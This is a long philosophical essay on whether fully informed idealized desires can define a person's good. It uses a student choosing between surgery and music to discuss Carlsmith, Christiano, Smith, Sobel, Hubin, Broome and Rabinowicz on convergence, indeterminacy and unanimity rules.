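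Another reply to Enoch compares value to color. Whether a shirt is red may depend on how it looks to people, but it still makes sense to check its color in daylight rather than under a green lamp. This is a good answer to the claim that idealizing always needs an independent truth. But if a shirt looked red in morning light and brown in the afternoon, people could simply agree to call it red, because little would depend on the choice. Ana's career, however, depends on which of her routes a theorist adopts, and a convention would give her no reason to follow it.

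### A procedure that is best in itself

Carlsmith considers three possible grounds for singling out a procedure: that it is best whatever anyone thinks of it, that the person's actual attitudes favor it, or that their idealized attitudes do.

The case for a procedure that is best in itself is strongest when the procedure corrects mistakes about means, like Lonnie's. But theorists usually expect it to do more, as Carlsmith notes. It also has to turn a person's conflicting desires into a coherent set.

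Carlsmith looks for a neutral test that would separate learning from brainwashing. One possibility is to discount any influence that would have worked whatever its content, such as that of a speaker who could persuade an audience of anything. But people become attached to whichever town they grow up in, and few would call that brainwashing. The test also misses some cases, since a harmful idea might persuade people because of its content. Carlsmith describes machines that produce bliss, whose users come to think that time in the machine is the highest good. The machines affect the brain in the same way as travel or romantic love, only more strongly. A list of facts about the machines wouldn't settle whether the users have become addicted or have discovered how good the experience is.

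We could also borrow standards from subjects where there is a right answer. If scientists do well to prefer simple theories, perhaps people should also prefer simple sets of values. But preferring simple theories makes sense in science if the truth is often simple, and on a full-information theory there is no independent truth about values that a simple set would be more likely to match.

Brandt excluded artificial relaxation because, according to Sennett, he wanted ethics to rest on facts and logic alone. But neither facts nor logic requires excluding it, and someone might think that relaxed people judge best. Carlsmith raises the same doubt about the common idea that people should reflect calmly: "Why a cool hour, instead of a hot one?"

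A defender could answer that preferring calm is a judgment about how to think, not about how to live. This is partly right, since we don't need to know whether surgery is better than music to see that a drunk person shouldn't be choosing between them. But the two kinds of judgment are hard to separate in Ana's case. Excitement may be part of what there is to appreciate in a concert, so having her listen in a detached mood arguably makes music look worse. A theorist can probably require accuracy without judging which life is better, but it is much harder to choose among accurate procedures without being arbitrary or influenced by such a judgment.

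### Letting the person choose the procedure

A value judgment might be acceptable if it were Ana's own. On this approach, the right procedure is the one she actually favors, including the order of learning and matters such as calmness and vividness.

Carlsmith thinks people's attitudes may be too unsettled to single out one procedure. Someone could favor different procedures depending on the weather, their breakfast or the books they have read lately. If Ana is torn between two orders in which to learn the facts, a theorist can't resolve this by idealizing her, because she is torn about how she should be idealized. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that disagrees about voting procedures to vote on them using the best procedure.

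He also asks why attitudes toward procedures should outrank other attitudes. Suppose that a man wants his coworker to suffer and also wants to be rid of this desire. The second desire doesn't obviously have more authority just because it is about the first, even if most people hope it prevails. Similarly, Ana's preference for studying surgery first is one preference among many, and it would be odd if it could override a lifelong love of music.

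If the person's first choice of procedure defines her good, she also cannot choose the wrong one. Suppose she picked an order and then learned that it would lead her to give up something she cherished. She would probably take this as a reason to doubt the order, but on this approach she has no grounds for doubt. Some people would choose to settle their beliefs early and remain ignorant for life, and a theorist who insists on informing them anyway is no longer deferring to their choice.

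### Approval by idealized attitudes

A person has an informed self only relative to some procedure for becoming informed. This is a problem for the reply that such people wouldn't choose ignorance if they were better informed, and that the right procedure is therefore the one their informed selves would choose. The theorist still has to say which procedure produces the self that chooses. If an informed self must choose that procedure too, the same problem arises again, and so on without end.

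Letting the informed self choose the standard does not easily solve the problem, because its choice may depend on the procedure that informed it. Suppose a theorist begins with procedure *p*₀. The self informed by *p*₀ chooses *p*₁ as the standard, the self informed by *p*₁ chooses *p*₂, and so on. The sequence may never settle on one procedure. Even if it does, it may settle on a different one when the theorist begins with a different *p*₀, and nothing in the sequence justifies the starting point.

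Adding more checks doesn't help. Carlsmith imagines defining value as what he would want if ten copies of him thought about it for a thousand years, while another ten spent a thousand years checking every step. He then asks why not a hundred copies, or a billion years, and compares this to a game of naming the largest number. In practice people stop when they run out of time, which is reasonable if they're only looking for good advice. But a theorist defining a person's good needs to explain why this stopping point defines it and a later one doesn't. Any stopping point seems arbitrary unless the person may simply choose without a standard.

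A theorist might try to end the regress by requiring that Ana approve of a procedure *p* after going through it, so that *A*(*p*) = *p*, but this test is too weak to single out one procedure. It does rule out any course of study that would leave her wishing she had gone about it differently. Let *s* be the route on which Ana starts with surgery and *m* the route on which she starts with music. After *s*, she cares most about being a surgeon, and she can see that *s* led her to care about it. She is glad that she started there, so *A*(*s*) = *s*. After *m*, she is equally glad that she started with music, so *A*(*m*) = *m*.

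Much worse procedures can also win the informed self's approval. Carlsmith points out that someone who could brainwash a person into caring only about paperclips could probably also get them to regard the brainwashing as enlightenment. The informed self's approval comes from values the procedure has just given it, so that approval is little evidence that the original person should trust the procedure. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* groups this kind of difficulty with several AI design problems in which the test for whether a process has reached its end refers to the process itself.

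### Small steps, each approving the next

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, agrees with Carlsmith that what an idealized self would judge good doesn't work as a definition of what is good, but he thinks it is still a useful heuristic. To avoid self-approval that comes too easily, he suggests taking "baby steps", with the person at each step approving the next. After a good night's sleep, Ana might approve of spending a month shadowing a surgeon. At the end of that month, a slightly better-informed Ana would decide what to do next.

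Christiano's proposal improves on self-approval because each change needs the consent of someone who hasn't yet undergone it. The person in Carlsmith's example would presumably refuse to be brainwashed into loving paperclips. Railton had the idea of extrapolating through a series of small changes in belief to predict where the series would lead, and Christiano adds the requirement that someone endorse each step.

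Christiano has used similar ideas in work on AI. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), he tried to define a precise goal for an AI by describing a process for working out what to value, though he didn't think this adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu describe a person delegating decisions to whoever they most trust, who can delegate in turn, so that the AI eventually serves the judgment of wiser people.

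He concedes that the method works best at the start, when people can fix the most obvious and urgent problems with their situation. After a few steps, they face hard questions about which kinds of idealization are best, and eventually about what to value. He also says that even the apparently simple steps involve value judgments, because a person isn't a single coherent entity and different procedures may balance their conflicting desires differently. He thinks this is easier to see in groups, where an early step can change who has power over the later ones.

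Small steps can also lead people astray so slowly that nobody notices. *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes people who breathe air that differs slightly from what humans are used to. They have no obvious symptoms but gradually go mad, and by then an observer may be unable to tell that anything is wrong. Approving each step doesn't prevent this, because approval isn't transitive. Ana may approve of what she will be like in a month, and a month later she may approve of the next month's changes, even though the original Ana would be appalled by what she is like after ten years.

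Christiano and his coauthors would have people reflect under conditions as close as possible to the ones humans are adapted to. They would give this priority over trusting whatever conclusion people reach under most conditions, because breathing most mixtures of gases might drive people mad. For Ana, this standard would exclude forty years of studying surgery alone in a windowless room. It wouldn't settle whether she should learn in a hospital or a conservatory, since both are ordinary places to learn.

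Small steps also don't guarantee a unique result. Ana might approve of a month in either place, and whichever she chose, she might then approve of staying another month. Two chains of approved steps could therefore lead her to different careers. This doesn't count against Christiano's heuristic, because he is looking for advisers whom a person could reasonably trust more than their present self, and there can be more than one such adviser. But a full-information theorist who used small steps to define Ana's good would still have to choose between the chains.

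## The view that different routes lead to the same desires

The convergence response to the indeterminacy worry is that Ana's routes would end in the same ranking, so a theorist wouldn't have to choose between them. Its defenders can accept that early lessons shape a half-informed person, because they expect later lessons to correct the effect. Ana may fall in love with surgery in March because she has seen nothing else. Once she knows music equally well, and has noticed how much of her enthusiasm came from learning about surgery first, her preference should depend on what the two lives are like and what she is like. Those are the same on either route, so if her rankings still differ, she probably has something left to learn on at least one route.

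Defenders of this view have to argue for it and can't make it true by definition. If they refused to call Ana fully informed until she reached an approved ranking, all her informed selves would agree, but only because that ranking was built into the definition of "fully informed".

### One person, many people, and shared beliefs

People who discuss convergence often confuse agreement within one person, agreement between people, and agreement in belief. A full-information theory needs agreement within one person, meaning that different routes to full information would lead that person to the same desires. Otherwise, there is no single set of desires that the person would have if fully informed.

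Agreement between people who take the same route is a separate matter. Let *R*(Ana, *p*) be the ranking that Ana reaches by procedure *p*. If she has a brother, Ben, agreement between them requires that

*R*(Ana, *p*) = *R*(Ben, *p*) for every admissible *p*.

Neither condition implies the other. If Ana ends up preferring surgery by every route and Ben ends up preferring music by every route, each has a determinate good although they disagree. If instead everyone ends up preferring whichever of the two they start with, Ana and Ben agree whenever they take the same route, but Ana's good is still undefined. Only the stronger claim that everyone reaches the same ranking by every admissible route guarantees both kinds of agreement.

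Ana's informed selves agree in belief almost automatically, since they all know the same facts. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, points out that fully rational people might also agree about what every person has reason to do in every situation, and still want different things for themselves. Similarly, the Ana who wants surgery and the Ana who wants music could agree about both careers, and even about how each of them came to want the one she does.

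### Smith's argument that reasons require agreement

The best-known argument for convergence concerns different people. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that there are normative reasons, considerations that justify acting in some way, only if all fully rational people would converge in their desires. He took his conditions for full rationality largely from Bernard Williams: a person must have no false beliefs, have all the relevant true ones, and deliberate correctly. Smith added that deliberating correctly includes trying to make one's desires more coherent and unified. *Converging on values* (Hubin 1999) gives a case that fits this idea. Two people want their friends, but not strangers, to flourish. They find no difference between friends and strangers that they are willing to call relevant, and both come to want everyone to flourish.

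Smith gave two arguments that justification requires convergence. First, if one person says there is a reason to keep a promise and another denies it, they seem to contradict each other, but both could be right if each means only "a reason relative to me". Second, without convergence, a person's reasons would depend on whatever desires they happened to start with, which Smith considered arbitrary.

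Smith didn't expect everyone to like the same drinks. He treated a taste as part of a person's circumstances, so a beer drinker can agree that a good wine bar would give him a reason to go there if he preferred wine. Smith also meant convergence in what people want for themselves. Two people who each want the larger slice of cake for themselves want different outcomes, but their desires have the same content from each one's own point of view. In *Convergence and the agent's point of view*, Howard (2024) examines whether Smith's view fits with reasons that depend on a personal standpoint, such as a parent's.

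Sobel tests the treatment of tastes with the philosopher Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. Gibbard's dislike of spinach is a taste, because he is willing to eat it in a situation where he likes it. His opposition to cruelty is an ideal, because he wants not to be cruel even in a situation where he wants to be cruel. Sobel concludes that Smith needs all rational people to agree about which preferences are tastes and to share the same ideals. These would include personal ideals, such as always dressing fashionably, which people can hold without thinking that reason requires anyone to hold them.

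Smith held that a person's fully rational desires don't depend on the desires she starts with. If he were right about everything except tastes, his claim would be stronger than a full-information theory needs. Ana would have different desires after a year in a hospital than after a year in a conservatory, but from either starting point she would reach the same fully rational desires.

The exception for tastes matters a lot in Ana's case, however. If loving surgery is a taste, both of her informed selves can accept the same plan, and so agree in Smith's sense: be a surgeon if you love surgery, and a musician if you love music. But nineteen-year-old Ana doesn't love either yet, so she can't use the plan to decide which love to acquire. If loving surgery is an ideal, the informed Ana who holds it wants to be a surgeon even in a situation where she would prefer to play quartets, and her two informed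 selves disagree.

### Sobel's reply applied to one person

Sobel answers the point about arguments by noting that two people can disagree about a third person's reasons. Suppose two of Ana's teachers argue about whether she has a reason to take up the violin. Even if her reasons depend on her own desires, both teachers are arguing about what Ana would want after deliberating properly. Sobel compares this to a question about how red wine affects the body. That question may be difficult, but the answer doesn't depend on who is asking.

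This works against Smith, but it assumes a fact about what Ana would want. If her routes diverge, one teacher may be right about the route that starts with music and the other about the one that starts with surgery. Part of Smith's argument therefore still applies within a single life. A theorist who makes reasons relative to each person needs that person's informed selves to agree, at least on the questions people want to argue about. Sobel was aware of such problems. He mentions that he, Velleman, Rosati and Loeb had all raised serious difficulties for the idea of ideal deliberation, but he sets them aside.

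On arbitrariness, Sobel says that his preference for chocolate ice cream gives him a reason to choose chocolate, even though he could rationally have lacked that preference. He also finds it hard to take seriously that nobody would have a reason to avoid pain unless all rational beings converged. He seems right about preferences that people already have. But Ana does not yet prefer either career, and the one she comes to love may depend on which folder she opens first. She could accept her temperament as part of who she is, but she has little reason to accept the order of the folders as part of who she is, so the charge of arbitrariness is stronger here than with ice cream.

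Smith also thought there was evidence that people would converge. He said that moral argument tends to produce agreement and has ended disputes that once looked as entrenched as today's. Sobel replies that much of this agreement came about for other reasons. Some arguments contained errors, some were addressed to people who were badly placed to object, and some persuaded people who already shared a moral vocabulary and upbringing. Smith would need cases in which people from radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and good reasoning.

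In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) now accepts that his attempt to show that rational people would converge failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Each examines the other's premises, rejects them on grounds that satisfy him, and arrives at a coherent set of beliefs and desires. Yet Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon ends up with a duty-based theory. Smith could not say which of them reasoned from bad premises without already knowing what is desirable, which the agreement of ideal reasoners was supposed to settle.

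The example also works with one person. A student might become like Shinger or Shcanlon depending on whose seminar she took first, and a theorist who wanted to call one outcome a mistake would face the same circularity.

Smith has since developed a different argument, which starts from what it takes to be a good example of an agent. He argues that ideal agents must want everyone to have the ability to learn and to satisfy their desires, and must want not to interfere with anyone's use of that ability. Even if he is right, both of Ana's informed selves could have these desires and still disagree about her career.

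### Why a Humean expects little from information

Smith's contrast between belief and desire helps explain why people's desires are less likely to converge if, as Hume thought, facts alone can't settle what to want for its own sake. If two people disagree about how often surgeons lose patients, the same evidence can correct both, because there is a true answer. Evidence can't correct desires for something for its own sake in this way, because they are neither true nor false.

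Some Humeans conclude that correcting a person's beliefs could never change such a desire, but Hubin thinks this is too strong. Someone who loves dangerous sports for their own sake might learn that they frighten his family and lose his enthusiasm, because he cares more about not frightening them. So information can change basic desires, but only through other desires, which Ana's early lessons may already have changed.

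Hubin argues more directly that correct deliberation can have more than one outcome. He calls one set of desires an admissible successor of another if a person could get from the earlier set to the later one by correcting false beliefs, adding relevant true ones and deliberating without rational error. His underdetermination thesis is that at least one set of desires has at least two admissible successors. He considers this almost certain, because there is usually more than one good way to make a set of desires coherent, just as several theories can fit the same observations.

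One of his examples, which he uses for a related point, shows how this could happen. Someone wants to eat strawberries, raspberries and oranges, but doesn't want blackberries or tangerines. They could make these desires more uniform by wanting all the berries and none of the citrus fruit, but wanting all five fruits would be just as uniform. Neither coherence nor the facts about fruit favor one result over the other.

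Deliberation could even magnify small differences. Hubin imagines two people, one of whom wants a slightly more progressive income tax than the other. As they learn more and make their views more systematic, one becomes a radical egalitarian and the other a supporter of laissez-faire. If deliberation can also magnify the differences within one person who is slightly more egalitarian on some days than on others, her final view could depend on the day she begins her studies.

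This doesn't show that Ana's own routes diverge. Hubin allows that features of a person's psychology might determine which successor they reach, though he regards those features as arbitrary. Smith can't use them, because the convergence he needs has to include every conceivable rational being, even one who wants others to suffer for its own sake. A full-information theorist who asks only about Ana can use any feature she keeps on all her routes.

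### Temperament and human needs

The psychological case for convergence starts from the features of a person that stay the same on every route. Ana has the same body, talents and temperament whichever career she studies first. If the sight of blood makes her faint and she never gets used to it, she will probably rank surgery low on every route. She also has needs that most people share, such as company, rest and a sense of being useful. Because her temperament influences her every day, its effects could outlast those of an early lesson, which may last only a month.

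Hubin gives two reasons why actual people's desires might converge even if rationality doesn't require it. Human nature may give people similar desires to begin with, and people may be inclined to reach agreement with those around them. The first reason could also explain why Ana would end up with the same desires on either route. The second gives less support for this, because she may come to agree with surgeons on one route and with musicians on the other.

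The case for this view is strong for some comparisons. Few people's needs for rest and company would be met by a life of constant pain and isolation, and a fully informed person would probably see this whatever order they learned things in. But shared needs are less help in choosing between good options. Both surgery and music could give Ana colleagues and make her feel useful. Her temperament is more specific, but it may also fit both careers. If she likes exact work with her hands and long hours of concentration, she could be suited to both surgery and the violin.

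A stable temperament could even cause Ana's routes to diverge. Suppose she is loyal by nature and quickly becomes devoted to whatever she takes up. She is equally loyal on both routes, so she stays with surgery on one and with music on the other. A more restless person might lose interest in whichever one she took up first and end up with the same desires on both routes. A stable temperament therefore doesn't guarantee that the routes converge, because that also depends on how the temperament responds to early lessons.

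### Campbell on why judges of lives would agree

Campbell's expectation that informed judges would agree has a firmer basis, because he asks them how satisfying a life feels, not whether they want it. His reasoning is clearest in the case of Mary, who samples thirty-one flavors of ice cream in an hour. Her ranking could go wrong in many ways. For example, she may have forgotten the fifth flavor by the end, or she may score a flavor lower after mint chocolate chip than she would after Lima Bean Delight.

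Campbell deals with the effect of order by having Mary rank her experiences of tasting the flavors, exactly as they occurred, instead of the flavors themselves. Mary can have each experience again as often as she likes. If the mint spoiled the next flavor, that is part of the experience she is judging. Anyone else who could have the same experiences would be as well placed as Mary to rank them, and Campbell thinks they would arrive at roughly the same ranking.

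He compares this to eating ordinary ice cream, where he doesn't choose how much to enjoy mint chocolate chip but recognizes how much he does. People who judge lives are passive in the same way.

The judges would agree only about what they believe. Both of Ana's informed selves could report that the surgeon's life would feel slightly better from the inside, while one of them still wanted to be a musician. This agreement would bring their desires closer together if both cared a great deal about satisfaction. But her different routes might lead them to care about it more or less, compared with achievement or usefulness.

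### Would reflection bring groups together?

Recent work on reflection is mostly about groups. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. They think this is unlikely, even with help from AI systems that could reason about ethics better than any human.

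They argue that today's agreement may be misleading. People with very different values all favor health and wealth because these are useful for almost any purpose. As people become better able to get exactly what they value, their aims may diverge. Someone who values pleasure might work toward a state of undifferentiated bliss. Someone who values satisfied preferences could regard that state as nearly worthless, since a person in it might have few preferences left.

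They also point out that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two walkers who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten meters, but may be far apart after a hundred miles. The same could easily happen with the different routes open to Ana, whose first lesson turns her slightly to one side or the other. But the comparison assumes open ground, so it doesn't establish that divergence would happen. In a valley, walkers who set out in different directions may both end up at the bottom, and defenders of convergence think that temperament and human needs have this effect.

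MacAskill and Moorhouse also point to what they call free parameters, choices that the facts and the rules of consistency leave open. Two people who both become classical utilitarians, and so want to maximize well-being understood as pleasure, could still disagree about which experiences are best. The method of reflection also has free parameters, such as how much weight to give intuitions compared with simplicity, or how far to move from one's original preferences. They argue that if there are no objective moral facts, people have little reason to expect their choices on all these points to match.

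Two people may set these parameters differently because they start with different intuitions. A single person has fewer such differences to overcome, so it is more plausible that different routes would lead her to the same desires. Still, Ana may have no settled view about how much weight to give simplicity, and her early lessons could give her one.

The Forethought essay also requires much closer agreement than Ana's choice does. It argues that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so small remaining disagreements could lose much of that value. Ana has only three careers to rank, so her informed selves could disagree about the exact value of many experiences and still all put surgery first.

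### What would count as evidence in one person

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that advanced AI will let each person simulate billions of processes of reflection, with different starting points and methods. If such simulations were accurate, they could directly test whether one person's desires converge, because every run could begin with the same nineteen-year-old Ana. Without them, nobody can watch her take both routes from the same starting point, because the first will have changed her before she begins the second.

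Researchers could instead assign similar students at random to study surgery first or music first, and compare the two groups at the end. Suppose 60 of the 100 students in each group prefer surgery. We would expect this result if both routes led to the same desires, but it is only weak evidence that they do. In each group, 40 students might prefer whatever they studied first, 40 whatever they studied last, and 20 surgery regardless of the order. Both totals would still be 60, even though the order determined what 80 of the 100 students in each group preferred.

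A difference between the groups is more informative. If 60 of 100 students preferred surgery in one group and 45 of 100 in the other, and chance didn't explain the gap, the order would have determined the preference of at least 15 in every 100 students. Such comparisons can therefore count against convergence much more easily than they can support it.

Better support would come from predicting each student's choice. Suppose researchers measured the students' temperaments and abilities beforehand and used a single rule, which ignored the order of study, to predict what each would prefer. The rule would be wrong on one of the two routes for any student whose preference depended on the order. If it failed for only 5 students in 100 in each group, then, again leaving chance aside, the order could determine the preferences of at most about 10 in 100. This would also be direct evidence that something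 stable in the students was leading them to the same preference by either route.

The researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as the same preference because, as Sobel warns, people can nearly always find agreement by describing desires more generally. All of Ana's informed selves may want a good life, or even skilled and useful work, but she asked which career to choose. The test would also have to concern desires for ends, not just means. If all the students stopped wanting to apply to a certain college because they learned it was closing, their agreement would be like Lonnie's change of mind about milk, which any order of learning would produce.

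No student would be fully informed by the end, so the trend would matter as well as the final result. If the gap between the groups shrank steadily from 30 in every 100 students after a month to 5 after three years, the effect of the early lessons would seem to be fading, as it does in some formal models of learning. If the gap fell to 15 in the first year and stayed there while the students went on learning, more information would be unlikely to close it.

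## Counting only what all the informed selves agree on

Even if some of Ana's routes to full information end in different rankings, those rankings may have a lot in common. A full-information theorist could count one option as better for her only when all her informed selves prefer it. The theorist then wouldn't have to pick one route or prove that they all converge, but would have to leave open which option is better for Ana when her informed selves disagree.

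### The rule and what it preserves

As before, *P* is the set of admissible procedures, and *R*ₚ is the informed ranking that procedure *p* produces. The rule is:

*x* is determinately better than *y* for a person if and only if *R*ₚ places *x* above *y* for every *p* in *P*.

Two options, *x* and *y*, are determinately equal if every informed self ranks them equally. If some prefer *x* and others prefer *y*, the pair stays unranked.

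The resulting ranking is transitive as long as each informed ranking is. If *x* is determinately better than *y*, and *y* than *z*, then every *R*ₚ places *x* above *y* and *y* above *z*. Every *R*ₚ therefore places *x* above *z*, so *x* is determinately better than *z*. But if even two informed selves disagree about a pair, the result leaves that pair unranked and is only a partial ordering.

Rabinowicz (2008), in *Value Relations*, defends a rule of the same form and admits a weakness in it. Many philosophers think that "better than" is transitive by definition. Under this rule it is transitive only because preferences are, and it is less obvious that preferences must be. A full-information theorist would need to require every informed self to have consistent preferences.

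Suppose Ana has three admissible procedures. She can study surgery first, study music first, or alternate between the two. Each informed self scores the careers from 0 to 100 by how much she wants them.

| Procedure | Surgeon | Musician | Clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery first | 90 | 70 | 30 |
| Music first | 75 | 85 | 40 |
| Alternating | 80 | 76 | 20 |

All three informed Anas prefer both surgery and music to the clerk's job, so both are determinately better for Ana than being a clerk. Surgery and music are unranked relative to each other because the music-first Ana prefers music and the other two prefer surgery. The two-to-one majority makes no difference, and neither does the strength of anyone's preference.

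The rule still narrows down which career is best for Ana. Surgery comes first on two of the rankings and music on the other, so "either surgery or music is best" is true on all three. Under supervaluation, a statement is true if it holds on every admissible way of making it precise. It is therefore determinately true that one of these two careers is best for Ana, although neither is determinately best. A friend who recommends the clerk's job is wrong, while a friend who recommends surgery is neither determinately right nor determinately wrong.

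### Why a range of scores is not enough

It would be simpler to give each career a range of scores: 75 to 90 for surgery, 70 to 85 for music and 20 to 40 for the clerk's job. The philosopher Joshua Gert proposed a similar method, in which each option's range represents how strongly a rational person might prefer it. He counts one option as better than another only if its whole range is above the other's.

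Rabinowicz shows that comparing ranges can miss a preference that all the informed selves share. Suppose a pay rise for surgeons adds 2 points to every informed Ana's score for surgery. All of them prefer the better-paid job, but its range of 77 to 92 overlaps the old range of 75 to 90, so Gert's test can't rank it higher.

Different numbers wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose that musicians also get a small raise, and that neither raise is large enough to settle the choice between the careers. For Gert's test to count both raises as improvements, the lowest score for better-paid surgery must exceed the highest score for ordinary surgery, and the same must be true of music. If ordinary surgery's highest score is at least as high as ordinary music's, the lowest score for better-paid surgery also exceeds the highest score for ordinary music. Better-paid surgery then counts as better than ordinary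 music, so the surgeons' raise settles the choice, contrary to what we supposed. If ordinary music's highest score is higher, better-paid music counts as better than ordinary surgery, and the musicians' raise settles the choice.

A weaker test would count one option as better if both ends of its range are higher. This handles the pay rise correctly, but it also makes surgery better than music, although the music-first Ana prefers music by 10 points. Ranges don't record which scores come from the same informed self. Rabinowicz therefore keeps each informed self's ranking whole and looks for what the rankings share, an idea he traces to the economist Amartya Sen's work in the 1970s.

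### Three readings of the gap

Philosophers disagree about what it means for surgery and music to be unranked.

Broome argues in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* that such gaps are a kind of vagueness. Some purples are neither definitely redder than a given orange nor definitely not redder, and "better" has borderline cases too. On the supervaluationist account he uses, a vague word has many "sharpenings", or precise ways of using it. If Ana's informed rankings are the sharpenings of "better for Ana", then "surgery is better for Ana than music" is neither true nor false.

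A second reading is that the careers are incomparable. The claims that surgery is better, that music is better, and that they are equally good are then all definitely false. Broome calls this "hard" incommensurateness and argues that betterness never has it. On this reading, it is also false that either career is best. Each is only unbeaten, meaning that nothing is better than it.

Rabinowicz's own reading is about which preferences are permissible. He belongs to a tradition, going back to the philosopher Franz Brentano, in which one thing is better than another if people ought to prefer it. Gert added that a preference may be permissible without being required. If it is permissible to prefer surgery and also permissible to have the opposite preference, Rabinowicz counts the two options as "on a par", a term from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who suggests that Mozart and Michelangelo are on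 a par as artists.

Rabinowicz accepts the incomparability reading's claim that neither career is better, but he calls two options "incomparable" only if reason permits neither a preference between them nor indifference. A parent who must choose which of her children to save may be an example. Ana's careers aren't incomparable in this sense, because each of her informed selves has a definite preference.

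His model doesn't transfer directly to a full-information theory. He assumes that the person is familiar with the options and sets aside what that familiarity requires, which Brandt and Railton tried to answer. A full-information theorist would also have to show that every admissible procedure leads to a permissible preference. Sennett's compulsive eater, whose craving survives full awareness of the dangers, suggests that this isn't obvious.

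The choice between the readings depends partly on how counterfactuals work. When Ana's informed selves disagree, Stalnaker's theory makes "she would most want surgery" indeterminate, which fits the vagueness reading. Lewis's theory makes it false, which fits the view that neither career is better. But Lewis's theory still makes it true that she would most want one or the other.

### Two choices that cannot both be right

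Broome's main argument for vagueness uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student in wartime France who had to choose between staying with his mother, who needed him, and trying to join the Free French forces in Britain. Broome imagines that the student turns down a fairly safe route to Britain and stays home. The next day only a more dangerous route is open, and he takes it. Neither choice looks like a mistake by itself, but he ends up on the dangerous route when he could have taken the safer one.

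If the gap is due to vagueness, the student has definitely made a mistake. On any complete ranking, if staying at home is at least as good as the safe route, it is better than the dangerous one. So on every sharpening, at least one of his choices was wrong, though there may be no fact about which one.

Ana could do the same. Suppose she turns down surgery with the pay rise and becomes a musician, then gives up music for surgery without the pay rise. The surgery-first Ana and the alternating Ana would say she was wrong to turn down surgery, while the music-first Ana would say she was wrong to give up music.

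On the incomparability reading, both of Ana's choices seem permissible, because she never takes something worse than what she rejects. Rabinowicz would reply that preferences must not run in a circle, and Ana's would, because she would have to prefer music to better-paid surgery, ordinary surgery to music, and better-paid surgery to ordinary surgery. Broome answers that she might have changed her mind between the two choices, and people can rationally reconsider a preference.

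Vagueness also comes in degrees. Suppose a pay cut takes 6 points off surgery. The surgery-first Ana still prefers it to music, by 84 to 70, but the alternating Ana now prefers music, by 76 to 74. Surgery at full pay beats music on every ranking where surgery at reduced pay does, and on one more. Broome takes this kind of pattern to show that surgery at full pay is closer to being definitely better than music. If both versions of surgery were incomparable with music, they would stand in the same relation to it.

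Broome once had another argument, based on what he called the collapsing principle. Under this principle, *x* is definitely better than *y* if *y* is definitely not better than *x*, but it isn't definite that *x* is not better than *y*. This would conflict with the unanimity rule. Suppose that two informed Anas prefer surgery to music and a third is indifferent. None prefers music, so music is definitely not better than surgery. But two prefer surgery, so it isn't definite that surgery is not better than music. The collapsing principle would therefore make surgery definitely better, while the unanimity rule would not, because the third Ana is indifferent.

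Elson gives a counterexample in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*. He prefers to spend his holidays in large countries, but otherwise doesn't care how big a country is. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. The principle implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, which could be true only if France were definitely large. It also implies that China is definitely better than France, which could be true only if France were definitely not large. Broome now accepts that the principle is not always true, though he points out that Elson's example is contrived and that the principle may hold in ordinary cases.

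Vagueness seems the most natural reading for a full-information theory. Each informed Ana has a complete ranking, but it is unsettled which of them the phrase "what Ana would want if fully informed" refers to. Broome's argument about the student is less decisive than it looks, however, since someone who sincerely changes his mind and ends up worse off for it may not have made a mistake at either point. In *Incommensurability and vagueness* (2009), Rabinowicz also doubts that vagueness rules out incommensurability, and shows how one model can contain both. In *Value relations revisited* (2012), he concedes that his original model faces several objections and tries to answer them by reinterpreting what a preference is.

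### How much a theory should settle

Bernard Williams thought that some indeterminacy was inherent in practical reasoning. In *Internal and external reasons*, he argues that a person has a reason to do something only if deliberation could lead them to it from what they already care about. He calls this starting point the person's motivational set, and it includes loyalties, projects and emotional habits as well as desires.

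Some cases are clear. If someone wants a gin and tonic but the bottle contains petrol, they have no reason to mix its contents with tonic and drink it. But deliberation also includes working out what would make for an entertaining evening, or deciding which of two conflicting projects matters more. A person may imagine an outcome so concretely that they stop wanting it, or start wanting something new. Williams concluded that what counts as rational deliberation has an "essential indeterminacy".

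*The indeterminacy of desire and practical reason* distinguishes two sources of indeterminacy in his view. First, imagination rather than rules guides deliberation. Second, there may be no fact about exactly what is in a person's motivational set, which would be a problem even if deliberation followed rules. For example, there may be no fact about whether Ana, at nineteen, cares more about being useful or about being admired. A theorist using a single procedure could then still get different rankings, depending on how he described her initial desires. The unanimity rule would therefore have to cover every acceptable description of those desires as well as every admissible procedure.

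Indeterminacy is less of a problem for Williams than for a full-information theorist. He distinguishes having a reason to do something from having most reason to do it, so Ana can have a reason to become a surgeon and also a reason to become a musician. But a theory of her good is supposed to compare the two careers.

Carlsmith argues for tolerating even a great deal of indeterminacy, since some people are bald although nobody can say exactly how much hair a bald person may have. He doubts that many of his idealized selves would want to maximize the amount of helium or eat as many bricks as they could, so devoting his resources to eating bricks would be a mistake. He also thinks he might reasonably prefer the world that any of these selves would create to the one he would create without further reflection. Similarly, people who can't agree on a voting procedure can all reject one that would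 make everyone lose horribly.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks some indeterminacy refutes the theory. But hardly anyone is tempted to eat bricks, and a theory of well-being should help with choices people find difficult. The rule does better with Lonnie, who is tempted by the milk and whose informed selves would all advise against it. Carlsmith suggests that the view of most of his idealized selves could still count even if a few disagreed, which the unanimity rule doesn't allow.

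### The same idea in economics

Economists have traditionally judged what is better for a person by what that person chooses. This becomes difficult when the person's choices depend on the frame, such as the default option, the wording or the time of day. Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose ranking *x* above *y* if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, whatever the frame.

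The 2008 working-paper version sets out the details. A choice situation is a pair (*X*, *d*), where *X* is the set of options and *d* is an "ancillary condition", such as which option is the default. An ancillary condition may affect what the person chooses, but a planner doesn't treat it as relevant to evaluating the result. Let *G* be the set of situations from which the planner takes guidance, and let *C*(*X*, *d*) be the options that the person is willing to choose in one of them. Then

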